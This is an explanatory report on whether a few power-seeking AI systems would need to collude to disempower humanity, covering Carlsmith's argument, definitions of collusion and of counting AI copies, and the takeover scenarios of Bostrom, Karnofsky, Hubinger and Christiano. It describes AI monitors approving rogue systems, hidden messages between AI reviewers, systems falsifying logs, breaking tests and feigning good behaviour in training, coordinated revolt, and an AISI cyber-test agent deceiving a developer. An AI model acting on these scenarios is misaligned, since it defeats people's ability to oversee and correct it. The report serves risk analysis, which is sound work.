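# Must a few power-seeking AI systems collude to cause a catastrophe?

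## How a few power-seeking systems could matter, and what counts as one system

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe by seeking power, which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction in ways that humans did not intend. They call an AI system misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers and users intend, and they worry that a misaligned system able to plan would find power useful for almost any goal. Most arguments for the danger require only some AI systems to seek power, not all or even most. But those few systems would share the world with people, institutions and many other AI systems, and it is not obvious how the few would overcome the rest. They might work together, which researchers call collusion, but people disagree about whether they would have to.

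The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, laid the argument out in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. In shortened form:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
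2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems meet inputs on which they do seek power, and collectively do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking scales, "in aggregate", to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
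6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at roughly 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

Premises 4 and 5 both begin with "some". Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the general argument as one about artificial agents with "a wide variety of goals", and treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of it. The broad claim supports the narrow one, because if power helps with nearly any goal, a mistake in a system's goals is more likely to lead to power-seeking. But premise 4 could hold even if the typical system is harmless. It could hold even if the harmful ones behaved well nearly all the time, because the standard in premise 3 covers every input a system meets, so a single failure violates it. Carlsmith also expects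 the number of developers to grow, and argues that although many may be careful, with enough of them some probably won't be.

Premise 4 is therefore fairly easy to satisfy, and the argument depends more on premise 5. Between the two comes what Carlsmith calls correction, in which people notice that a system is seeking power and stop it. Correction can be easy, as when a laboratory sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. In general, a power-seeking system has to get past its checks, meaning the people, institutions, security measures and other AI systems that could detect or stop it. Carlsmith expects future checks to be much better than those of 2021, partly because AI will strengthen them. He also points out that a system could outperform the best individual humans without outperforming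 large human organisations that have good technology, including AI systems that do what their users want. Other misaligned systems might also get in a power-seeking system's way if their goals conflict with its own.

AI systems could disempower humans without any single system taking control. Carlsmith compares the human position to that of chimpanzees today: no one person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees have no say in it. Many misaligned systems, some competing and some cooperating, could exclude humans in the same way, and the harm from many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe even if no single one caused it. But Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" in a scenario where basically all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and also drive most scientific and economic growth. That is very different from a few bad systems among many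 good ones. Anyone who argues that a smaller share of misaligned systems could disempower humans has to explain why the other systems and people would fail to prevent it.

### What collusion means

Economists and lawyers generally use "collusion" for secretive cooperation between two or more parties at someone else's expense. The standard example is firms that jointly keep prices high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion more loosely, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In this report, "unwanted" means unwanted by the people the systems are meant to serve, so two systems that cooperate on a task their users gave them are not colluding, however closely they work together.

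Collusion can be explicit, when the parties communicate, or tacit, when they don't. Suppose a company has two AI systems review each other's code. They collude explicitly if one sends the other a hidden message proposing that each approve whatever the other submits. They collude tacitly if, without exchanging messages, each approves the other's suspicious code because it expects the same favour in return. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction will apply well to AI systems, which may communicate in ways that look nothing like human communication.

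They also drop two conditions that the word usually implies. The first is intent. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues, whose work Hammond and colleagues describe, found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally. The likely explanation is that the algorithms learned to keep prices high together. This evidence comes from margins rather than an observed agreement, and the programs were simple compared with current AI models. But the harm to drivers doesn't depend on whether the programs intended it.

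The other condition is competing interests. In the textbook case, each firm would gain by undercutting the others, so collusion succeeds only if the firms resist that incentive. AI systems might have no such incentive. If they all pursue the same outcome and their users don't, they are what Hammond and colleagues call "jointly misaligned", and they can cooperate without having to deter each other from defecting.

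Even this broad definition excludes some cases in which systems' decisions match. Two systems can make matching decisions because a common cause shaped both, with no communication at the time of acting. Hammond and colleagues call such correlation necessary but not sufficient for working together. If two reviewers overlook the same flaw because the same training data taught both to overlook it, they are not cooperating. This is a correlated failure, in which several systems go wrong together because of a shared cause. The result may be identical for the person relying on the reviewers, but the remedies differ, since cutting off communication between the reviewers would not fix a blind spot that both already have.

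### Counting systems

The number of AI systems depends on what counts as one. Training a modern AI model produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. A company can load the same weights onto many machines and run many copies at once, each of which is called an instance. Copying costs so much less than training that, as Hammond and colleagues note, a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances. One system could mean an instance, a set of weights, a model family (the successive versions and specialised variants that a developer derives from a common origin), or everything that one company sells.

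*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, takes up the problem because courts will need to know which AI did what. In its imagined case, a household assistant called Claude offers to speed up a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI systems from several other companies, and together they end up connecting the house through a defence contractor's network. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

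Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems should be counted by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. But if both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's misdeeds and sign over her property, and the law does better to treat them as one. AI copies could be like either pair, depending on their goals. Copies that want "the user gets help" are satisfied no matter which of them helps. Copies that each want "I am the one who helps" have separate goals even if their weights are identical, because one copy's help doesn't satisfy another.

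Nobody can read an AI's goals from its weights. Arbel and colleagues add that instances may exist for only seconds, that developers replace an agent's parts over time, and that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Even a single model within one company may be hard to count as one system. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives the example of a model that is trained one way to write code and another way to criticise it. If the model can tell which task it is doing, its behaviour in each role may form its own pattern, and it could be useful to think of the model as two agents.

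In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith proposes a cruder rule, under which each copy of a set of weights is a separate AI. He used to prefer a rule closer to that of Arbel and colleagues. Under that rule, instances formed one agent if they worked towards the same impartially described outcome and belonged to the same lineage, so an altruist's clones would be the same agent as the altruist, but an egoist's clones would not be the same agent as the egoist. He admits that the new rule gives odd results. For example, a single conversation with a chatbot may draw on several copies of the weights, and it feels wrong to call that a conversation with several agents.

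Still, counting each copy as a separate system has the advantage of treating collusion between copies as something to find out. If a thousand copies of one model counted as a single system, they could not, by definition, collude with each other, whatever they did.

Carlsmith puts less weight on the number of systems than on how easily they can coordinate, whether they share goals, and how correlated their alignment is. Developers might monitor messages even between copies of the same model, which would make coordination harder. Systems with the same long-term goals are on the same side from the start, while systems with different goals need a deal that each expects to benefit from. Copies of one model are more likely than other systems to share goals, but each could want power for itself, like clones of a selfish man. Correlated alignment means that if one system is misaligned, others are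 more likely to be misaligned too. The correlation is very high between copies with the same weights, and Carlsmith thinks some correlation plausibly extends to later generations and even to systems from rival companies that train in similar ways.

### Alone, together or separately

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of power-seeking. It is unilateral when one system's efforts are enough to produce the outcome in question. The classic case is a system with a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Power-seeking is coordinated when several systems work together, by explicit agreement or by anticipating one another, as when an AI monitor recognises that another system is grabbing power and approves its actions anyway. It is uncoordinated when several systems act independently. In Carlsmith's hypothetical example,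 one company's best model goes wrong, people use a second company's model to help stop it, and the second model then goes wrong too, without helping the first or expecting help from it.

He thinks humanity may well avoid a single all-powerful system, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems holding any one system back. The more people rely on AI systems to check each other, the more they stand to lose if those systems collude, or if each separately stops working for the people who instruct it.

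A scenario with several power-seeking systems also needs more explanation than a scenario with one, starting with why all the relevant systems are misaligned. Suppose that three companies each have a one-in-ten chance of producing a misaligned model (the numbers are invented). If the risks are independent, the chance that all three models are misaligned is one in a thousand. If the whole risk comes from one flaw in a training method that all three companies use, the chance is one in ten.

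An account of AI collusion has to explain how the systems would coordinate and why they would benefit. Systems with different values must divide whatever they win, so each may get much less than it would from winning alone. Carlsmith asks why a large group of people, or of psychopaths, doesn't get together and steal everything Bob owns. Law and conscience are part of the explanation, but organising the theft is also a nuisance, each thief's share would be small, and there is no particular reason to pick on Bob. The last point matters because misaligned systems that are willing to make deals could make one with humans, in which the humans keep a meaningful share of power. The account therefore also has to explain why the systems would prefer to deal with each other.

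An account without coordination avoids all of that, but it has to explain why the failures would happen close together. If they come years apart, people can catch and correct one before the next begins. Carlsmith suggests two ways failures might cluster. A war or natural disaster could make grabbing power more attractive to many systems at once. Or one system's open attempt could give others a reason to act, because its capture might leave them worse off or because they might share in its success. If they join the first system for a share of the gains, their actions are no longer clearly uncoordinated.

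These extra conditions don't by themselves make the multi-system stories less likely than the unilateral one, which has fewer steps but requires a far more capable system.

### An example with three companies

Suppose company A runs 10,000 copies of one model, and companies B and C each run 5,000 copies of a model of their own. Training gave A's model a goal that nobody intended. So far, only five of its copies have been in circumstances where that goal leads them to seek power, for instance by trying to take over some of the company's servers. How many bad systems are there?

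| What one counts | Total | Bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that have sought power | 20,000 | 5 (1 in 4,000) |
| Copies that have the unintended goal | 20,000 | 10,000 (half) |
| Sets of weights | 3 | 1 (a third) |

Of the 19,995 systems other than the five in the first row, 9,995 are copies of the same misaligned model that have not yet met the same circumstances. Readers who hear that "a few" systems are seeking power will probably overlook this and picture all 19,995 as ready to help stop the five. If company A assigns some of these copies to watch the five, the monitors will have the same unintended goal as the systems they watch. Whether they would act on it depends on the goal. If it is an outcome in the world that any copy could bring about, the monitors have a reason to help the five. If each copy seeks power for itself, the monitors may have a reason to report them.

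How systems are counted also affects whether a catastrophe required collusion, even if everyone agrees on what happened. Suppose one of the five gets its weights onto an outside server and multiplies there, and the new copies take over. Carlsmith is inclined to call that unilateral, despite the number of copies at the end, because the loss of control stems from a single AI. Suppose instead that the five succeed because other copies of A's model, assigned to review their work, knowingly let it through. This is collusion if each copy counts as a system, but not if all copies with the same weights count as one.

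That disagreement goes away once company A hires B's model as the reviewer. Collusion then takes two systems under either way of counting, and B's model must also be misaligned, able to coordinate with A's, and better off siding with A's model than with its own users. If the models from A, B and C instead fail separately in the same month, and together the failures overwhelm the people responding, there has been no collusion.

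The five copies might also get help from people or AI systems that were not seeking power, whether or not those helpers knew what they were helping with. Such help does not fit neatly into Carlsmith's three kinds, which sort cases by what the power-seekers do. But his 2021 report does list payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways a misaligned system might obtain human labour.

### Four answers

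One view is that a single system is enough, because a sufficiently capable one could overcome every check without help. A second view is that several systems would be needed but could easily work together, since similar training would give them similar goals or ways of reasoning. A third is that collusion is fragile, and that developers can prevent it by keeping AI systems different from one another, with different information and incentives. A fourth is that a few systems could cause a catastrophe without colluding with other power-seekers, either by recruiting people and AI systems that don't seek power or because separate failures add up.

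## The view that one system is enough

A single system would need no partners if it were so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could stop it. Nick Bostrom made this the classic picture of AI takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task, with a lead large enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. In two other versions of the view, a system no smarter than a person might copy itself until it outnumbered its opponents, or a system might use a weapon that nobody could defend against in time.

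### A lead that nobody can close

One project could pull far ahead if AI systems began doing AI research. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a laboratory whose AI matches its best researchers can run many instances of it on the computers that trained it. This speeds up work on the next generation of AI, and in principle that work could continue without humans.

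Carlsmith describes an extremely simple model in which any small lead eventually becomes an arbitrarily large one. For example, suppose a system's capability x grows at a rate equal to its square, dx/dt = x². Then x = 1/(T − t), which rises without limit as the date t approaches T. With time in months, a rival three months behind has capability 1/(T + 3 − t). A year before T, the leader is only 1.25 times as capable as the rival. It is 4 times as capable one month before T and about 31 times as capable three days before. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never change. Carlsmith doesn't think the model holds once one adds real-world complications.

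The lead would also have to be enormous. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post about Bostrom's book, readers discussed whether a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought a much smaller increase would be enough, since the team could steal resources or take control of armies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets seized than to get away with stealing everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially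 if it surprised most of the world. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Why an easy takeover needs so little explanation

If a system did have such a lead, it would be fairly easy to explain why it used it. Carlsmith treats the AI's decision as a comparison between its best plan for seizing power and the best thing it could do otherwise. In symbols (which are not his), the AI goes for power if

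pS + (1 − p)F − C > N

Here p is the chance of success, S is how much the AI values the power it would win, F is how it values failure, C is how much it minds what the attempt would require, and N is the value of its best legitimate option.

Suppose that N is 10, F is −100, and the AI doesn't mind anything it would have to do, so C is zero. If the AI values total power at 1,000, it will try for it whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If it values total power at only 11, barely more than its ordinary work, the chance must be above 99 per cent before it will try.

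Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" when an attempt is highly likely to succeed, and "non-easy" when the chance is lower but not trivial. In the easy case p is close to 1, so the consequences of failure hardly matter and even the second AI makes the attempt. Ease alone doesn't reduce C, since an AI could be sure of winning and still be unwilling to lie or kill. But if many different paths lead to power, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out, such as a deception that falls outside its own definition of lying. When a takeover is easy and many paths lead to it, the condition reduces to S > N. Bostrom's example is a system that is told to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded.

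S > N is a weak condition, but some systems would fail it. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to seize power and then use it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales contrasts a trading system that wants to make as much money as possible forever with one that wants to give good advice on one trade within the next minute. The second has little reason to control civilisation. Bales accepts that taking over might serve even such a narrow goal if it were easy enough, but he says this relies on strong assumptions about how powerful AI systems will be and how well they can coordinate. Carlsmith adds that if developers could reliably instil many inhibitions, such as against hacking and manipulation, they might block most of the paths to takeover.

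Bostrom also thought an AI might take risks that a government would not. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 and did not use it to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that hold humans back in that position don't apply to artificial systems. People are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would accept any odds better than even. An AI could value resources this way, but that is a much more specific claim about its goals than S > N. In non-easy cases, an argument for takeover has to include claims of this kind.

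### One system that becomes many

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than humans, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level system already has the hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky estimated, using figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that it could run several hundred million for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there were billions.

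Karnofsky expects that an AI population of this size would find some way, partly with the help of human allies, to secure servers that people couldn't switch off.

Karnofsky's argument explicitly assumes that the copies cooperate. He asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and then asks whether those systems would win. One objection is that AI systems controlled by different companies and governments would keep each other in balance. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the systems were willing to coordinate against humans. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that AI systems could win a war against humanity, but it gives no reason to expect them to fight on the same side.

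The company's several hundred million copies would start out doing the company's work. If one in a hundred turned against it, the rebels would still outnumber the US armed forces, but the other copies would outnumber the rebels 99 to 1. The argument works only if most of the copies join in or at least stand aside, and that would be collusion under Carlsmith's way of counting, which treats every copy as a separate system.

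It would be different if one system escaped and made the copies itself. That would still count as unilateral, and the escaped system could decide what its copies worked on. Bengio and colleagues think collusion may come naturally to instances of the same system if they share the same goals. But the escaped system would have to find its own computers to run on, while the company kept running the original population. Karnofsky thinks this would be easier in a world where people had built few AI systems, since there would be less competition for server space. In his scenario with an enormous population, then, humans build and run most of the copies, while the case that most clearly involves a single system begins with one copy and very little hardware.

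### When attack is easier than defence

Bengio and colleagues argue that one superintelligent system could do immense damage even if friendly superintelligent systems helped defend against it, because some attacks are much harder to stop than to launch. Their example is an engineered pandemic. A defending AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and mass production would still take months or years, and a great many people could die in the meantime. The attacker could also strike again before the defenders had finished.

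Friendly AI systems weaken this argument less than they weaken Bostrom's. Every strong defender makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, but a cleverer defender can't do much to shorten a clinical trial. The number of capable systems also matters differently, because at most one system at a time can have a decisive strategic advantage, whereas any sufficiently skilled system could launch an attack of this sort. If each of 100 such systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so (the figures are invented), the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent.

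It is harder to see why a power-seeking system would want to do this. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself would have caused a catastrophe without gaining power. Bengio and colleagues say that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware until robots became about as dexterous and common as people. Before then, a pandemic would kill the people who keep its computers running, so a system that wanted to survive would have good reason to wait.

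### What single systems can do now

Some of the most direct official evidence of what one AI system can do alone comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take human experts around 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and that it also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, which it had failed to do in April.

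AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which so far had much stronger security and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached their objective in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models a goal and left them to work out how to reach it. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand such runs would cost $168,000, so an attacker with modest funds could attempt many intrusions at once.

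These results cast serious doubt on the claim that an AI can't stay on track through a long operation without human guidance. They are much weaker evidence about how a system would fare against opposition. The hardest network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the models' usual safeguards were off. AISI notes that the April tests didn't penalize actions that would trigger security alerts. In terms of the inequality above, the models lost nothing by failing, and their success rates estimate p with most of the opposition missing.

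Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a similar caution from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He said the newest result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation and isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

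iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the one accidental test against real people. In July 2026, an agent strayed outside an AISI exercise and tried to deceive a software developer. The developer refused the agent's code, and AISI ended the runs within about an hour of a security alert.

All of these systems were also carrying out an attack that people had asked for, even if one picked the wrong target. Success at that is evidence of skill but doesn't show that the systems would seek power on their own.

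### The other AI systems in the way

Carlsmith's reply to Bostrom is largely about the kind of opposition that AISI's tests leave out. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could break out of the strongest containment people could build today and would then have several plausible ways to take over. But by the time it arrives, there will be many slightly weaker AI systems, including earlier generations at the same company, and developers can use them to improve security, test the monitoring and watch the new system. Rival projects will probably also have powerful systems and be close behind. Carlsmith also thinks it's unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over many fast, easily copied systems that are only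 somewhat better than humans.

The superintelligence could try to extend its lead by improving itself, but other systems would be watching. It might also have to train new AI systems that differed from it in important ways, and it would then need their cooperation.

Bales also argues that an AI might do better to trade with people than to attack them, because an attack risks retaliation. People would probably try to shut the AI down, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. Even less sophisticated systems would reduce the attacker's advantage, and where several advanced systems compete for power, humans might ally with some against others. Bales notes a complication from research on international trade by the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig. They found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely,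 because each country then depends less on any one of the others. By analogy, trade might do most to prevent conflict in a world with only one advanced AI.

The threat of retaliation also deters only a system that humans could hurt. As Bales notes, a sufficiently capable AI might have nothing to fear from people or gain from their labour. It would then have little reason to control them, though it might still take the resources they live on. He concludes that radical human disempowerment is most plausible under very strong assumptions about AI power, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

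Carlsmith's own reply reassures him less than one might expect. He calls a situation "global vulnerability" when humans keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because people actively prevent them. The extreme case is one system with a decisive strategic advantage, and people would have to rely on other powerful AI systems to avoid it. Those systems could sabotage the security work to help the first superintelligence, perhaps before it exists, or each could separately stop working for humans. Developers can try to keep powerful systems from coordinating, but Carlsmith suspects this would be quite difficult. He expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to global vulnerability of some kind. People could learn more from mistakes if the systems were unlikely to succeed in taking power, because humans would probably still be in control after a failed attempt.

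His reasoning about easy takeovers also applies to groups. If a group of systems could take over easily and in many ways, its members would have little reason to worry about failure, and their inhibitions would probably not stop them. But members with different goals would have to divide the power they gained. The AI that values total power at 11 and its ordinary work at 10 would seek power if it were certain to succeed alone. If it had to split that power equally with a partner, and half the power were worth half as much to it, it would be giving up 10 for 5.5. So the very weak assumption about goals that was enough for a single system is not enough for this pair, unless both want the same outcome and have nothing to divide.

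## The view that shared training makes collusion easy

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably want the same outcome, which would leave them with nothing to divide as partners. He expected the systems in use at any one time to be so similar that they would all be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree, which he called homogeneity. Many organisations could gradually adopt systems that are all basically alike, so homogeneity doesn't require sudden progress or one company controlling AI.

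### Why the systems would resemble each other

Hubinger's reasons are mostly economic. Copies are cheap, so a developer that has trained one advanced system will run many copies of it. If a job needs a specialised system, the developer will probably fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further for that job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the first system than to build their own.

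Some will build a rival anyway. A government, for example, may not want to depend on another country's AI for its national security. But a failed training run would be very expensive, so the cautious choice is to copy a method that has already worked. Hubinger expects the similarity to last as systems improve, because developers will often build the next system from the current one or use the current one to help align it. Small and reckless groups will eventually be able to build something equal to the first advanced system, but he thinks the leading systems will be so far ahead by then that the newcomers won't threaten humanity's survival.

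One reader of the argument supported it with the history of aircraft. People have built many kinds of flying machine, including balloons, helicopters and rockets, but the planes that fought each other in any one period were much alike. Nearly all First World War planes were biplanes, mostly with cloth stretched over a frame. Those of the Second World War were metal-skinned monoplanes, and the German Me 109, British Spitfire and Japanese Zero differed only in details. The reader suggested that very different designs are rarely evenly matched, and that people soon drop the worse one.

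Other readers objected that the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work, and both did. They also objected that the comparison depends on the category one picks, since fighter planes are very similar but vehicles in general are not. The first reader answered that rivals need the same skills, so even if each side used separate AI systems for persuasion, science and engineering, each system would resemble its counterpart on the other side. That is a reasonable argument about design, but similar designs are little evidence of shared loyalty, since Spitfires and Me 109s were similar planes that fought on opposite sides.

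Anthropic and OpenAI each train their own leading models, so Hubinger's argument depends, between companies, on rivals copying each other's methods. Models trained with similar methods are less alike than models running the same weights.

### What this would mean for "a few"

Hubinger thinks aligned and misaligned AI systems are unlikely to exist at the same time, so he concludes that humans and aligned systems are unlikely ever to have to fight or bargain with misaligned ones. If he is right, a few misaligned systems will rarely face many aligned ones.

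Suppose ten companies each release a model, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned (the numbers are invented). If the risks are independent, discovering that one model is misaligned doesn't change the risk for the other nine, and on average about one of those will be misaligned. Now suppose instead that there is a 9 per cent chance of a flaw in the companies' shared methods that makes all ten models misaligned, and that without this flaw each model has only about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. The risk for each model is still 10 per cent. But if an investigator picks one model and finds it misaligned, there is a 90 per cent chance that the other nine are misaligned for the same reason.

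Homogeneity doesn't make misalignment more likely in this example. If the investigator finds the model aligned, that rules out the shared flaw, and the risk that each of the others is misaligned falls to about 1 per cent. This is why Hubinger considers the first advanced system so important. Whether developers align it properly will probably determine whether its successors are aligned.

The same correlation is a problem for anyone who relies on several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of this strategy depends on how correlated the layers' failures are.

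### Three claims that can come apart

To get from shared training to easy collusion, the argument needs three claims:

- Systems with similar training will be aligned or misaligned to a similar degree.
- Systems that are similarly misaligned will share goals.
- Systems that share goals will be able to coordinate.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose that each of company A's 10,000 copies of one model, from the earlier example, seeks power for itself. The copies had the same training and are misaligned to the same degree, so the claim about similar alignment is true. But they have 10,000 rival goals, so the claim about shared goals is false.

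Suppose next that company A fine-tunes half of the copies to review code, and this happens to remove their desire for power. The claim about similar alignment then fails, because copies that started from the same weights differ in whether they are misaligned.

Finally, suppose that every copy wants the same outcome and doesn't care which copy brings it about. Each runs on a separate network, can't tell whether the others have noticed an opportunity to act, and expects the company to shut it down if it acts alone. These copies may never manage to act together, even though they share a goal.

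Selfish copies might still collude. Hubinger expects that they could cooperate fairly well, and bank robbers can work together without caring about each other's wealth. But the copies would need a bargain and some reason to trust it, and homogeneity had seemed to make collusion easy because no bargain would be needed.

### Whether fine-tuning changes what a system wants

The most persistent critic in the discussion of Hubinger's argument did not accept that similar training methods imply similar alignment. The critic expected future systems to have similar learning algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and thought that alignment would depend significantly on the data. People were already fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 for various tasks. The critic did expect most systems to end up similarly aligned, but only because people would work hard to align them.

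Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters less once a system is general enough to do every task its users need, because fine-tuning then mostly determines which task the system does. If such a system has a goal other than doing its work, it will probably keep that goal whether it is writing code or keeping accounts. When the critic asked how these systems would differ from GPT-3, Hubinger agreed that they would be relatively coherent optimisers with objectives of their own, though he was quite uncertain about this.

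Whether shared training makes collusion easy therefore depends a lot on what kind of thing a trained model is. If it is an agent that has settled goals and can do many jobs, fine-tuning might not change those goals. If it is closer to a collection of learned habits, fine-tuning could replace many of them, and two models built from the same base could behave very differently when they get a chance to seek power.

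Another reader expected similar learning algorithms to produce different trained models. Once someone has trained a system from scratch and it works, someone else will do the same, however expensive it is, and fine-tuning might turn a model into more or less a different one. Another objection was that a second developer might skimp on alignment if it contributed little to everyday performance. Hubinger answered that anyone building an AI would want it to be aligned, and that the easiest way to align it would be to copy the previous developer's approach. This seems too optimistic if alignment is expensive and easy to separate from the rest of training. The second developer would also need to know what the first one's approach was.

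An intermediate position is that only systems from the same company will share values. If so, copies of one model could collude easily while models from rival companies kept each other in check.

### Why misaligned systems might want the same thing

Two systems can be equally untrustworthy but have completely different goals. The critic asked why unintended goals in particular should match, and another reader guessed that they would be more or less random. Hubinger disagreed because he thinks training tends to produce stand-ins for the intended goal that are simpler or quicker to act on. These might look random to people but still be much the same in every training run.

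Suppose a company trains a model to resolve customers' complaints, and the model ends up with the goal of closing complaints whether or not the customers are satisfied. A rival's model could acquire the same goal from similar training. Research that found larger networks' predictions vary less between training runs gives this some indirect support, although systems can make similar predictions without having similar goals.

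Hubinger's more direct reasons were that copies of one model start with the same goals, that fine-tuning mostly preserves those goals, and that a deceptive system that helps to build its successor could pass them on.

But even if both companies' models want to close complaints, each might care only about the complaints in its own queue. They would then be like the copies that each want power for themselves. The critic argued more generally that even identical systems can come into conflict if each cares about its own situation. Humans are structurally very similar, but they still fail to coordinate and strike bargains.

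Hubinger expects AI systems to be much more alike than people are. The critic expects the opposite, because people all come from the same evolutionary process and grow up in fairly similar environments, while AI systems learn from very different ones. GPT-3 learned from text, for instance, whereas AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes. AI systems can vary that much, but AlphaFold isn't a plausible power-seeker, and the general-purpose systems that worry Hubinger have much more in common.

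### How many systems could fail at once

Systems may not need shared goals to turn on humans together. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades. Humans no longer understand many of these activities in detail, so they increasingly train AI systems on results, measuring what happens after a system acts and reinforcing whatever scores well. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring.

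Training on results can reward a system for corrupting the measurements. The system might flatter the people who evaluate it, write code that breaks their tests, falsify logs or compromise a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AI systems jointly disempower humanity so that nobody can go back and lower their scores. People will punish the cheating they catch, but this could teach a system either not to cheat or to cheat only in ways that people can't detect. Christiano says it is unclear which it would learn. He also thinks a system could plausibly come to care about something arbitrary and behave well in training only to avoid being changed.

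One badly behaved system wouldn't usually be a serious problem in this world, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. But systems with the same flaw face the same choice. They all behave well while a takeover is impossible. Once they could take over together, it makes sense for each to join if it expects the others to.

Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, which has two equilibria (situations that persist because nobody gains by acting differently alone). In one, every system obeys because it expects the others to crush a rebel. In the other, nothing deters the systems from rebelling because each expects the others to rebel too.

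The events that could lead obedient systems to revolt are much like those Carlsmith suggests for clustered failures. A war would make it harder for people to notice and respond to problems, and strange behaviour by a few systems would make human control look weaker and encourage others to join them. Systems might also tell each other that it is time to revolt. The more easily they could overpower humans together, the fewer would need to revolt before the rest followed.

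Each system in this story may want control only of its own reward. It doesn't need the others to care about that reward, as long as they are too busy seizing control of their own to stop it. Copies that each want power for themselves could therefore revolt together, provided that one copy's success didn't leave the others worse off. In Carlsmith's terms, this would be coordinated power-seeking even if the systems exchanged no messages.

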